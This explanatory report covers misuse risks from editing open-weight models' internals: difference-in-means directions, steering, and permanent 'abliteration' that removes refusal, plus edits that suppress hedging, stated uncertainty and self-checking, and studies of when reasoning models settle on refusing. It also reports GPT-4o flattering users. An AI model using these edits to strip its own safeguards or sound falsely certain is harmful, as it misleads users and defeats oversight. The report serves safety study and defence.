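# Misuse risks from editing the reasoning behaviour of open-weight AI models

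## How a behaviour can be edited inside an open model

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. People often call these models open source, but "open-weight" is more accurate because most developers who publish weights don't release the training data or training code. Well-known families include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

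A person who has a model's weights can not only prompt it but also read and change the numbers it computes between a question and its answer. Researchers have used this access to strengthen or weaken particular tendencies, such as expressing doubt, rechecking earlier steps, and refusing requests that would help someone do harm. The edits are small and take little computing power, which makes them a misuse concern and also one of the better tools for studying how models work.

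### What downloading the weights permits

A hosted model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it through a chat window or a programming interface. According to the definitions in *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the developer can therefore change the model, limit access to it or take it offline, and can monitor who uses it and for what purpose.

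*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the safeguards that are lost when a model's weights leave the developer's servers. A hosted service commonly runs separate programs that scan prompts and answers and block the dangerous ones. A developer can release the same filters with open weights, but whoever runs the model can leave them switched off. The developer also can't monitor use, check who the customers are or close an account, because no traffic passes through its servers. The remaining safeguard is the caution that training put into the weights, which anyone who holds them can alter.

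In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot withdraw its open-weight gpt-oss-120b in this way, and that model had over three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could train the refusals away, and that OpenAI could neither add protections afterwards nor revoke access.

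Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe release as one-directional, since a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The framework has some credibility because Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind it, is a Chinese developer of open models. They expect the risk from frontier models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and retraining the largest models takes a lot of computing power and skill. This barrier is lower than it sounds, because the smaller gpt-oss model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, and once one capable person has shared an altered copy of a model, everyone else can download it.

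The same access has large benefits, which Tse and colleagues describe in detail. Outsiders can audit a model, hospitals and firms can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and small language communities can adapt a model that its developer didn't intend for them. Much research on the inner workings of models, including nearly every experiment below, requires this access.

### Four ways to change what a model does

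Prompting changes a model's input but not its weights, so a new conversation without the prompt starts from the original behaviour. Anyone can try it on both hosted and open models. A jailbreak is a prompt whose wording gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise decline.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples. The training program compares the model's output with each example, adjusts the weights to bring the output closer to it, and repeats this many times to produce a new set of weights. Some companies also let customers fine-tune hosted models through the company's own interface, but there the company can monitor what customers train on.

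In steering, a program adds a fixed vector to the model's internal numbers, or subtracts one, while the model runs. This requires no training run or special wording in the prompt, and the original behaviour returns when the program stops. The fourth way, direction removal, deletes one component of those numbers, either while the model runs or permanently in the weights. Both methods require control of the system running the model, which users of a hosted chatbot do not have.

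### Where the edits act

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream; in both gpt-oss models the list has 2,880 entries. The list starts out as a learned code for the token and then passes through a stack of layers, 24 in the smaller gpt-oss model and 36 in the larger. Each layer reads the list, computes something from it, and adds the result back in:

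new list = old list + contribution from attention + contribution from the feed-forward network

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, while the feed-forward network works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final list of numbers into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. An activation is the list at one layer for one token. Because each layer adds to the list rather than replacing it, a change at one layer affects the input to every later layer.

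Before answering, a reasoning model writes a chain of thought, working text in which it tries approaches, tests them and sometimes abandons them. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) compared five reasoning models with five ordinary ones on 100 tasks. The reasoning models wrote 27.6 sentences on average, while the ordinary models wrote 14.4, and a larger share of the reasoning models' sentences expressed uncertainty or switched to another approach. A reasoning model generates its chain of thought token by token, as it does its answer, so an edit to the residual stream affects both.

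*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) points out that a chat model without a chain of thought has to decide whether to refuse by the first words of its reply, whereas a reasoning model may decide at any point in its reasoning.

### From two averages to a direction

An activation of 2,880 numbers is a point in a space with 2,880 dimensions, and many researchers hypothesise that models store concepts as directions in that space. If so, moving an activation along the right direction would make the text more hedged, more formal or more French, and moving it the opposite way would make it less so.

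The usual way to find such a line is called difference in means. Researchers collect texts in which the model shows a behaviour and texts in which it does not. They run the model over both sets, record the activations at a corresponding place, and average each set. Individual texts differ in topic, length and vocabulary, and the averaging washes those differences out as long as they are equally common on both sides. Then they subtract:

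d = mean activation with the behaviour − mean activation without it

The length of d measures how far apart the two groups are. Dividing d by its length gives r = d / ‖d‖, a vector of length one that points in the same direction.

The method is weak when its condition fails. If the hedged texts are also longer or more technical, d points partly towards length or technicality, and an edit along r will change those too. The researcher cannot detect this from the arithmetic alone.

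Venhoff and colleagues used a variant for behaviours that appear in the chain of thought. They had no matched pairs of reasoning with and without a given behaviour, so they took the average over passages that showed it and subtracted the overall average. GPT-4o labelled the passages, so any labelling mistakes affect the directions. They tested the directions on three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which are small models trained to imitate its reasoning. On 50 tasks not used to find the directions, adding the uncertainty direction made the models express more uncertainty, and subtracting it made them express less. It is therefore realistic to suppose that a direction for hedging exists.

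### Steering and direction removal

With r in hand there are two things to do with it. Steering takes an activation x and moves it a chosen distance a along r:

x′ = x + a·r

A positive value of a increases the behaviour and a negative value reduces it. The edit applies the same shift to every activation, whether or not the behaviour was present in it.

Direction removal looks at x first:

x′ = x − r(r·x)

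The dot product r·x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Since r has length one, this is the distance that x extends along r. The formula subtracts that distance, so r·x′ is always zero. An activation with no component along r does not change. Papers call this operation ablation.

For example, a toy model might have activations of two numbers each, which average (4, 5) over sentences that hedge, with phrases like "this may be" or "I am not certain", and (1, 1) over sentences that state things flatly. Subtracting the second mean from the first gives (3, 4), which has length √(9 + 16) = 5. Dividing by that length gives r = (0.6, 0.8).

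At a token where x = (5, 2), the component along r is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6, which represents a fair amount of hedging. Removal subtracts 4.6 times r, which is (2.76, 3.68), and leaves (2.24, −1.68). This has no component along r, so the model has lost this way of representing hedging. Steering with a = −2 subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (3.8, 0.4), which still has a component of 2.6 along r, so the model hedges less.

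Suppose further that the toy model has a second behaviour, say checking a sum before reporting it, and that this one varies along the direction (1, 0). Nobody set out to touch it. Its strength is simply the first number of the activation:

| Activation | Hedging, along (0.6, 0.8) | Checking, along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited: (5, 2) | 4.6 | 5 |
| After subtracting 2r: (3.8, 0.4) | 2.6 | 3.8 |
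| After removing r: (2.24, −1.68) | 0 | 2.24 |

Removal lowered checking by more than half, and steering lowered it by about a quarter. The size of each drop depends on the overlap between the two directions, measured by their dot product, which is 0.6 here. Removal subtracted 4.6 units along r, which lowered checking by 0.6 × 4.6 = 2.76. Steering subtracted 2 units, which lowered it by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. When two behaviours' directions overlap, editing one behaviour along its direction also changes the other. If the overlap had been negative, both edits would have strengthened checking.

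If the second direction had been at right angles to r, the overlap would have been zero and the edit would have left that direction unchanged, at least at that layer. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found pairs of directions at exact right angles and removed one of each pair. The other direction still weakened in later layers, because a layer's contribution is not simply proportional to its input. The toy calculation therefore gives only the immediate spillover, and measuring the later effects requires experiments.

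In the toy example, the flat, unhedged sentences averaged (1, 1), which has a component of 1.4 along r. Removal sets that component to zero, which puts the edited model somewhat beyond the state that confident writing normally produces. It may never have been in such a state during training.

### Making the removal permanent

Everything in the residual stream is written there by the model's weight matrices. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used this to remove a direction by editing the weights. They changed the matrices so that none of them could write a component along r, instead of deleting that component each time it appeared.

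In the toy model, a layer that would have added (5, 2) to the stream adds (2.24, −1.68) after the edit, which has no component along r. The stream is the sum of such contributions, so it has no component along r either. Arditi and colleagues prove that the result is identical to removing that component at run time.

The two versions differ in how easily people can misuse them. To use a run-time edit, each person must set up software that intervenes in the model's computation. Edited weights are an ordinary model file that loads into the same programs as the original and runs at the same speed, and people can use it without knowing anything about directions. Practitioners call the procedure "abliteration" when it removes refusal.

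### The 2024 finding

Refusal means declining a request because answering would be unsafe. Developers train chat models to refuse, and people knew before 2024 that fine-tuning on harmful examples could remove this behaviour. Arditi and colleagues tested whether refusal corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activations. They studied 13 chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed candidate directions by subtracting its mean activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones, then kept the candidate that performed best on a separate set of requests.

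The researchers tested the direction by removing it and by adding it. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. When the researchers removed the direction, the models refused far less often and gave unsafe answers instead. When they added it, the models began to refuse harmless requests. One model, asked for three health benefits of yoga, declined because yoga can be dangerous. The first test shows that the models needed this direction to refuse, and the second shows that adding it was enough to cause refusal.

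The standard measure of such an edit is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers after an attack, as scored by a judge that is usually another model. On the 159 requests of the benchmark HarmBench, the permanent edit raised the rate from 7.0% to 79.2% for Qwen 7B and from zero to 22.6% for Llama-2 7B. The 22.6% was measured with the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation. Without it, the edited Llama-2's rate was 79.9%, and anyone running their own copy can remove the system prompt. The attack success rate depends on the model, the edit, the requests, the judge and the test conditions, so figures from different papers can seldom be compared directly.

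The result was striking because little else changed. For the largest model in each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics moved by at most 1.5 points. Across all 13 models, only two fell outside the range that chance would explain. Scores did fall consistently on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods. Llama-3 70B, for instance, dropped from 61.8 to 59.5. Arditi and colleagues note that the test's questions on conspiracy theories and stereotypes are close to the kind that models refuse, which would make this drop a mild case of the spillover in the toy example.

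The edit described in "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" required no examples of harmful answers and, according to the paper's ethics statement, less than $5 of computing for a model with 70 billion parameters. The paper calls its findings an existence proof and says they might not carry over to larger or later models. It also acknowledges that the meaning of the direction is unknown and might be refusal, "harm", "danger", or something without a ready name.

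### One direction or several

Zhao and colleagues (2025), whose results *Minionese* (2026) summarises, extracted one direction for the harmfulness of a request and another for refusing it, and showed that the two work separately. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal without removing the model's internal signal that the request is harmful.

Wollschläger and colleagues challenged the claim that a single direction controls refusal. They used an optimisation procedure, rather than subtracting averages, to search for directions that changed refusal but left answers to harmless requests alone. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found cones, which are regions of activation space built from as many as five perpendicular directions, where randomly drawn directions also controlled refusal. The wider cones contained many directions with only weak effects. They also found several directions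 that barely affected each other at any layer, and in the small Gemma model they examined, removing these together had more effect than removing any one of them. Their optimised direction also reduced the damage on TruthfulQA by 40% on average, which suggests that part of the side effect seen in 2024 came from the crude way of estimating the direction and not from refusal itself.

Models decline requests for many reasons. A request may be dangerous or incomplete, ask for something the model cannot do, or treat the model as a person. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a direction for each of 11 such categories. The directions were clearly different, typically overlapping by 0.4 to 0.6, with some pairs close to right angles. Yet steering along any of them had much the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful and harmless requests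 together. The choice of direction mostly changed how the model declined, from giving a legal warning to asking for more detail.

The "shared knob" claim calls for some caution because, at the strengths used for the main results, most models refused nearly everything, which makes it hard to tell whether one direction works better than another. The paper also reports the same trade-off at weaker settings, though refusals in the non-safety categories rose a little more slowly there.

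Removing the directions gave less uniform results. In Gemma 2 9B, removing any single category's direction led the model to answer at most 14.1% of the harmful requests it had previously refused, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories led it to answer 81.1%. In Qwen, the single categories ranged from 0.9% to 73.5%, and the mixture reached 87.1%. These results suggest that the various kinds of refusal share a common part, which the mixture captures and a narrow sample may miss.

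This partly reconciles the two camps. A model can contain many refusal-related directions and still lose most of its refusals when one is removed, if that direction lies along what the others share. The newest evidence fits this explanation well for some models and less well for others. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) removed a single direction from OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model from the research institute Ai2. Refusal fell from 25% to zero, while the model's moral judgments hardly moved (0.73 against 0.75). This is a modest test because the refusal rate was low to begin with. In gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, he found that the chain of thought could lead the model either towards or away from refusing. Yamaguchi and colleagues also report that removing one direction works less reliably on reasoning models and reduces their general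 ability more.

Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared older and newer releases in five pairs of open models and found no uniform increase in resistance to the edits. Few of these researchers doubt that the edits work on ordinary chat models, but they disagree about how much of refusal depends on any one direction. The disagreement matters most to anyone building a defence, because a safeguard that hides or reinforces one direction protects a model only as far as refusal depends on it.

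## Suppressing doubt and self-checking

Refusal is the best-known target of these edits, but the same arithmetic also works on behaviours that look less like safeguards. A reasoning model's chain of thought contains expressions of doubt, switches from one approach to another (backtracking), and checks of earlier steps (reflection). Backtracking and reflection overlap, and many studies count both by searching for words such as "wait". Anyone who can steer a model can make all three behaviours rarer. This could do harm by making wrong answers sound more certain to readers and by causing the model to correct fewer of its own mistakes.

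Venhoff and colleagues found directions for doubt and backtracking in the same experiment. They used 500 tasks in ten categories, from mathematical logic to creative problem solving, and three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. On new tasks, subtracting either direction made the corresponding behaviour rarer. They plot these changes without giving numbers, so the experiment is better evidence that the edits work than of how strongly they work. They cut off every response at 1,000 tokens and scored only how much of the text showed each behaviour. They did not measure accuracy, so it is unclear whether the steered models solved fewer tasks. The directions for doubt and backtracking overlapped moderately, so an edit along one should also affect the other behaviour.

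### Sounding sure and being sure

In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025), Ji, Yu and colleagues distinguish the doubt that an answer expresses from the doubt that the model's behaviour reveals. They call the expressed kind verbal uncertainty and define it by its effect on a listener:

verbal uncertainty = 1 − Pr(claim | answer, question)

Suppose a model is asked to name the 29th largest city in England. "Bournemouth" and "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" make the same claim, but a listener might think it 90% likely after the flat answer and 50% after the hedged one, so the verbal uncertainties would be 0.1 and 0.5. In practice, Ji and colleagues had another language model score how doubtful each answer sounded.

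Semantic uncertainty is about whether the model keeps giving the same answer. To measure it, the researchers sampled several answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and computed the entropy of the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If ten answers all name Bournemouth, the entropy is zero, whatever their wording. If they are split evenly among five cities, the entropy is log 5, or about 1.6, which suggests guessing.

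How unsure a model sounds (verbal uncertainty) often doesn't closely match how much it is guessing (semantic uncertainty). In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the two was 0.59 on one set of factual questions, 0.38 on another and only 0.05 on a third. The dangerous combination is high semantic uncertainty with low verbal uncertainty, where the model is guessing but sounds sure.

Ji and colleagues found that a single direction controls verbal uncertainty in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with seven or eight billion parameters. They computed it as the difference in mean activations between the questions that drew the most and the least doubtful answers. The direction from one question set also worked on the other two. To calibrate the models, they steered along this direction to add doubt when answers varied more than their wording suggested, in proportion to the gap. The rate of confident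 false answers fell by a relative 29.6% on average.

In Llama 3.1 8B, confident errors fell from 32.4% of responses to 22.3%. Most of the errors that disappeared became abstentions, which rose from 19.1% to 27.9%, and correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%. On one question set, a control with random vectors cut confident errors from 40.2% to 35.2%, while the uncertainty direction cut them to 26.2%.

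Reversing the sign of this safety tool can suppress doubt. Ji and colleagues tried this while checking that the direction worked, and the answers became less doubtful in all three models, though Qwen responded weakly. The test scored only how the answers sounded, but the edit adds no information, so a model steered this way would sound surer without having better grounds for its answers.

In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles in which logic determines whether the answer should be hedged. For example, if a pencil is in the red, white or blue box but not the white one, the model should say that it might be in the blue box, not that it is. They then edited the model's features, which are separate components that an auxiliary network extracts from its computation. Suppressing 20 features tied to uncertainty cut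 the share of correctly hedged answers from 99% to zero. Suppressing 20 features tied to certainty did not change the confident answers, and neither did suppressing random features.

Their explanation is that this model uses assertive wording by default, and a small group of features overrides that default when the evidence is incomplete. If so, doubt is easy to remove because little of the network produces it. The same features also affected whether the model answered "I don't know", which matters because edits to abstention can also weaken refusal. The result comes from testing one small model, with its chain of thought switched off, on puzzles far simpler than most real questions.

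A model's numerical confidence is just as easy to change. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) asked models to rate from 0 to 100 how sure they were of answering a question correctly. Steering raised Mistral-7B's average rating on competition mathematics from 64.7 to 99.0, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 23.1. A separate direction in the activations tracked how often the model got a question right, and it was almost at right angles to the direction for stated confidence. An edit can therefore raise the stated rating to nearly 100 while the activations still contain a better estimate of the model's accuracy that the rating doesn't reflect.

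In this test the models rated their confidence without solving the problems. When they did both at once, stronger steering also lowered accuracy. Chat versions of the same models left less room to raise confidence, since two of the three already rated theirs at about 88 before steering.

### Would more people believe the errors?

None of these steering experiments tested how people respond to the edited answers, and none involved fraud. The argument that suppressing doubt would deceive more readers is therefore based on studies of ordinary hedging.

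The closest evidence comes from *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), an experiment that added hedges to exactly those turns where an AI partner was wrong. People accepted 59% of the wrong turns without hedges and 34% with them, while their acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. In another condition, an automatic measure of uncertainty placed the hedges and missed some errors. Acceptance of those missed errors rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, which may mean that occasional hedges make unhedged statements look more trustworthy. The experiment added hedges, whereas an attacker would remove them, but well-placed hedges clearly made people less likely to accept errors, so removing them should take away that protection.

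Hedges give readers limited protection even before an attacker removes them. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the wrong answers from unedited models carried no hedge, so removing every remaining hedge would change the wording of at most about a quarter of the errors. The hedges did carry some information, since 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. But that second error rate is still too high for readers to treat an unhedged answer as reliable, even when nobody has edited the model.

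Readers also interpret hedges differently. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages what range of confidence various phrases conveyed. Italian and Hindi speakers rated the least confident phrases higher than the other speakers did, while Japanese speakers rated the most confident ones lower. The effect of removing hedges would probably vary by language, and an average from English speakers may not apply to speakers of other languages.

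The edit seems to add little to deliberate fraud, because a fraudster can ask the model for a confident tone without access to its weights. Steering might help in long automated conversations, where an "I can't verify this" could alert the victim, but the studies above did not test that.

A more plausible victim is someone who downloads an altered model without knowing about the edit. In principle, the permanent weight edit described earlier works for any direction. A person who asked such a copy medical or financial questions would see confident answers and have no reason to suspect that someone had removed the warnings. The altered model could also mislead its creator by stating a faulty technical instruction as confidently as a correct one.

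### Turning down self-checking

Expressed confidence and self-checking are connected inside the model. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters each. In 84% to 89% of runs, the chain of thought contained only one distinct answer, but the model proposed it five to nine times on average before stopping. The researchers asked for a confidence rating after each proposal and computed a direction from the activations behind high and low ratings.

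Adding that direction raised the ratings, as expected. It also made the next word 22 to 34 percentage points less likely to begin a backtrack, depending on the model. When steering continued from a proposed answer onwards, the models made about four fewer further proposals and wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens on average. On one mathematics competition problem, the unedited Olmo 3 model proposed the correct answer, 107, and immediately began to question it, whereas the steered model proposed 107 and finished.

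However, a direction computed from the difference between stopping and continuing changed backtracking but had much less effect on stated confidence. Rewriting a proposed answer in more confident words also prevented far less backtracking than the internal edit to confidence did. An attacker who edits a model to sound sure may therefore also reduce its checking, intentionally or not.

The edits are only partly selective. In *ReflCtrl* (2025), steering two small distilled models on school mathematics removed 75% to 85% of the tokens spent on reflection, but also 34% to 44% of the other reasoning.

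Chang, Lee and Wu (2025), in *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models*, looked at how much a model's answers depend on reflection. They gave two small models mathematics problems together with a worked solution that contained a deliberate error, followed by a single word or symbol. What followed the solution determined the level of reflection:

| Level of reflection | What followed the flawed solution | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy, Gemma3-4B |
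|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered | A cue to reconsider, such as "Wait" | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Intrinsic | A neutral symbol | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| None | An instruction to give the answer | 0.05 | 0.15 |

In one of the problems, a driver 180 miles from home drives 135 miles back, but the flawed solution gives the remaining distance as 180 miles. When instructed to answer, the model repeated 180. After a neutral symbol, it continued and reached 120, which was also wrong. After "Wait", it did the subtraction and got the correct answer, 45.

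These accuracies come from the wording alone, not from steering. Chang and colleagues computed directions from the contrast between levels, then steered along them in separate tests on mathematics and on predicting the output of short programs. Steering against reflection lowered accuracy more than steering towards it raised accuracy, and steering towards reflection never worked as well as adding the cue. They conclude that suppressing reflection is easier than stimulating it, probably because stopping needs only a signal to finish, while reflecting requires going back through the steps and finding the error.

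That asymmetry favours an attacker, but the evidence for it is narrow. Both models are small, and neither is the kind of reasoning model that Cheng and colleagues studied. The errors also came from solutions the models had not written, and correcting those may differ from correcting their own.

### Where backtracking directions come from

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found that part of the backtracking direction exists before reasoning training, even though ordinary chat models rarely backtrack. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with the version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning text. They ran both models on the same chains of thought and computed a direction from each model's activations shortly before the backtracking began. The two directions were similar, with an overlap of about 0.74.

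Adding the original model's direction to the reasoning model made the reasoning model backtrack about as effectively as adding its own direction did. Neither direction made the original model backtrack. Fine-tuning seems to have connected an existing internal signal to a new behaviour. It is unclear what the signal represents, but it does more than make words like "wait" more likely, because the original model's direction barely points towards such words.

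The signal is also only part of the mechanism. It was often present when the model did not backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. Ward and colleagues suspect that several such signals work together. There is a similar dispute over whether refusal depends on one direction or many. They studied only one reasoning model, so other models may not show the same pattern.

Finding a clean direction is harder for self-checking than for refusal. To study refusal, researchers can collect harmful and harmless requests in advance, but reflection appears unprompted in the middle of a chain of thought, and they usually locate it by searching for telltale words. Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether those words mark stable behaviour. They identified 541 points where a small distilled model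 had apparently begun to reflect or change approach, then restarted the model ten times from just before each one. At 93.3% of the points, the behaviour came back in fewer than eight of the ten attempts, and at 54% it never came back.

Most of the points in a typical sample are therefore only weakly related to reflection, and averaging over them makes the direction less precise. Zhuang and colleagues kept the 36 reliable points and removed the part of the resulting direction that represented the subject matter of the questions. Their direction suppressed about as much reflection as SEAL, an earlier keyword-based method, but left the model more accurate, at 78.4% against 73.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. Random samples of 36 points brought no improvement.

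Their direction also worked on two other models of the same size and architecture without being extracted again. This matters for misuse because one person's work on one model can be reused on similar models. The result also suggests that some of the damage in earlier experiments came from crude directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues found for refusal.

### What less checking does to accuracy

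Both scores were higher than the unedited model's 60.8%, so suppressing reflection had made the model better at mathematics. This is probably because each response was limited to 4,096 tokens. A small model that keeps rechecking can reach the limit before it gives an answer, and an edit that makes it stop sooner will then raise its score. The unedited model scored only 18.2% when the limit was 1,024 tokens, which supports this explanation. An attacker with limited computing power might see the same benefit, but one who can let the model run longer probably would not.

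In other experiments, suppressing reflection changed accuracy only a little. In *Reflection Steering* (2026), Qwen3-30B-A3B used about a fifth fewer thinking tokens on three test sets, while its accuracy changed by between +0.1 and -1.5 points. In *From Emergence to Control* (2025), suppressing reflection in a model with 1.5 billion parameters shortened its answers to MATH-500 without reducing accuracy, although a small push towards more reflection raised accuracy by 12%. When Cheng and colleagues steered their three models from the start of the response, accuracy fell by an average of 0.4 to 2.3 points across five test sets. The largest loss they highlight was on the AIME, a difficult American school competition, where Olmo 3 fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so that drop is based on few answers. Most of the drop disappeared when steering began only after the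 model had written 5,000 tokens, perhaps because early steps shape the later ones.

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) gives the clearest account of when the harm from suppressing doubt becomes serious. Vitenko used a pair of models that translate activations into written descriptions and back. Where a Qwen3 model was about to question its work, he changed the description to predict another step of the solution, then derived a steering direction from the resulting difference in activations. Steering with it removed about 90% of the paragraphs that opened with an expression of doubt.

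On easy problems this cost almost nothing. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, wrote 45.8% fewer tokens on a set of school mathematics problems and lost 0.82 points of accuracy. On MATH-500, which sorts its problems into five levels of difficulty, the loss grew from zero at the lowest level to 2.0 points at the fourth and 8.2 at the fifth. Vitenko then tried four sizes of model on 128 competition problems:

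| Model size, in parameters | Accuracy before the edit | Change in accuracy, in points | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.0% | −7.0 | 14.1% |
| 8 billion | 72.7% | −3.2 | 11.1% |
| 30 billion | 76.6% | −5.4 | 11.6% |
| 235 billion | 83.4% | −5.6 | 22.5% |

Larger models did not reliably avoid the drop in accuracy. The natural explanation for the drop is a loss of self-checking, and the trace from which Vitenko built his direction shows how a check can help. The model had calculated an area of 624 for a shape whose area the problem gave as 288. It then pointed out the contradiction, looked for the mistake, and eventually reached the right answer. On MATH-500, random vectors of the same strength did not lower accuracy, so the disturbance alone does not explain the drop there.

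Vitenko does not claim more than this, and his tests do not separate missing checks from other effects of steering. On the competition problems, the smallest model switched into Chinese in 37% of its runs. Counting English expressions of doubt is also an imperfect measure of checking. In one example, the model wrote its checks in Chinese when the doubt words were banned outright.

For now, someone who wants a model with less self-checking has to give up some useful checks along with the many useless ones. In the smallest model, 42.6% of doubtful paragraphs began when the model already had the right answer, and the check left that answer unchanged in 97% of those cases. Vitenko could predict fairly well which checks would correct an error, with a predictor that scored 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But two attempts to steer more selectively did no better than steering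 everywhere.

The edit weakens a model on problems that are hard for it, where its help would be worth most to an attacker. Yet a loss of three to eight points still leaves the model useful to an attacker, and the largest model in Vitenko's test still solved almost 78% of the competition problems. These experiments use questions with short answers that a program can mark, so they do not measure the effect on longer projects. Those might suffer more, because an uncorrected early error can spoil later steps.

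An attacker who wants competent technical help would normally leave self-checking alone, and would suppress it mainly if that also made the model less likely to refuse. Chang and colleagues raise this possibility, noting that jailbreaks often push a model to respond immediately and may work by cutting off reflection. They inferred the risk from earlier jailbreak research and did not test it. Their experiments used mathematics and programming problems but no harmful requests. Whether they are right depends on how much a reasoning model's refusals rely on its chain of thought.

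## Refusal in models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model's refusal can form while the model reads the request, while it writes its chain of thought, or as it moves from reasoning to answering. The timing affects how someone could remove the refusal. If it forms by the end of the request, editing the model's activations at that point should be enough, as in a chat model. If it forms during reasoning, the chain of thought could restore a refusal that this edit had weakened, or the edit could steer the reasoning itself towards compliance.

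### How much the outcome depends on the chain

Yamaguchi and colleagues studied two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They took 1,946 harmful and borderline requests from five public benchmarks, and for this test they added 500 more borderline ones because gpt-oss-20b refused so much of the original set. For each request a model wrote five separate chains of thought, then five answers from each chain. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1:

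score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

Refusal is rated 1 if the model declined and 0 if it did not, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A high score means the model gave a detailed and plausible harmful answer.

If a model's decision is fixed before it starts reasoning, the chain it writes should not matter, so answers from one chain should vary about as much as answers from all five. If the decision depends on the chain, answers from the same chain should agree. For example, if one chain always leads to a score of 0 and another always to 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 across both chains but zero within each.

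| Model | Standard deviation across all answers to a request | Standard deviation with the chain fixed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the chain roughly halved the spread in the two DeepSeek models and almost eliminated it in gpt-oss-20b. These averages overstate the effect somewhat, because small groups of answers look more uniform than large ones. If one of 25 answers scores 1 and the rest score 0, the standard deviation is 0.196 across all 25 but averages 0.08 within the five groups, even if the chain had no influence.

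Individual requests provide more convincing evidence. For one request, the distilled Llama model complied fully in all ten answers sampled from each of two chains and always refused after the other three, so the chain clearly determined the outcome. On most requests, gpt-oss-20b refused whichever chain it wrote, which could mean either that the outcome was set early or that its reasoning reliably reached the same conclusion.

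### How early the outcome settles

Yamaguchi and colleagues then picked 32 requests per model for which the chain was decisive, cut each chain after every sentence, and had the model finish it ten times from each cut. In the distilled Llama model, the outcome often settled after the first sentence. Two openings that restated one request in nearly the same words led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00. The same openings had a similar effect on the distilled Qwen model, which learned from the same teacher. A decision that depends on such small differences in wording involves little deliberation. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome settled more gradually over the chain.

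In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) argue that most of the decision comes earlier still. They studied Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b on harmful and harmless requests. For each model, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to predict from the first token of the chain whether the model would finally refuse or comply. Its accuracy, averaged over refusals and compliances, was 76% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. The first word itself predicted very little, so the information was in the activation. The signal was weak through most of the request and rose sharply near the end, just before the model began to write.

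They also cut reasoning chains short at various points and sampled eight answers from each cut. If q is the share of those answers that refuse, 4q(1 − q) measures disagreement. It is zero when all eight agree, 0.44 when one differs, and 0.875 on average if each answer is a coin flip. After only 20% of the chain, average disagreement was below 0.2 in every model.

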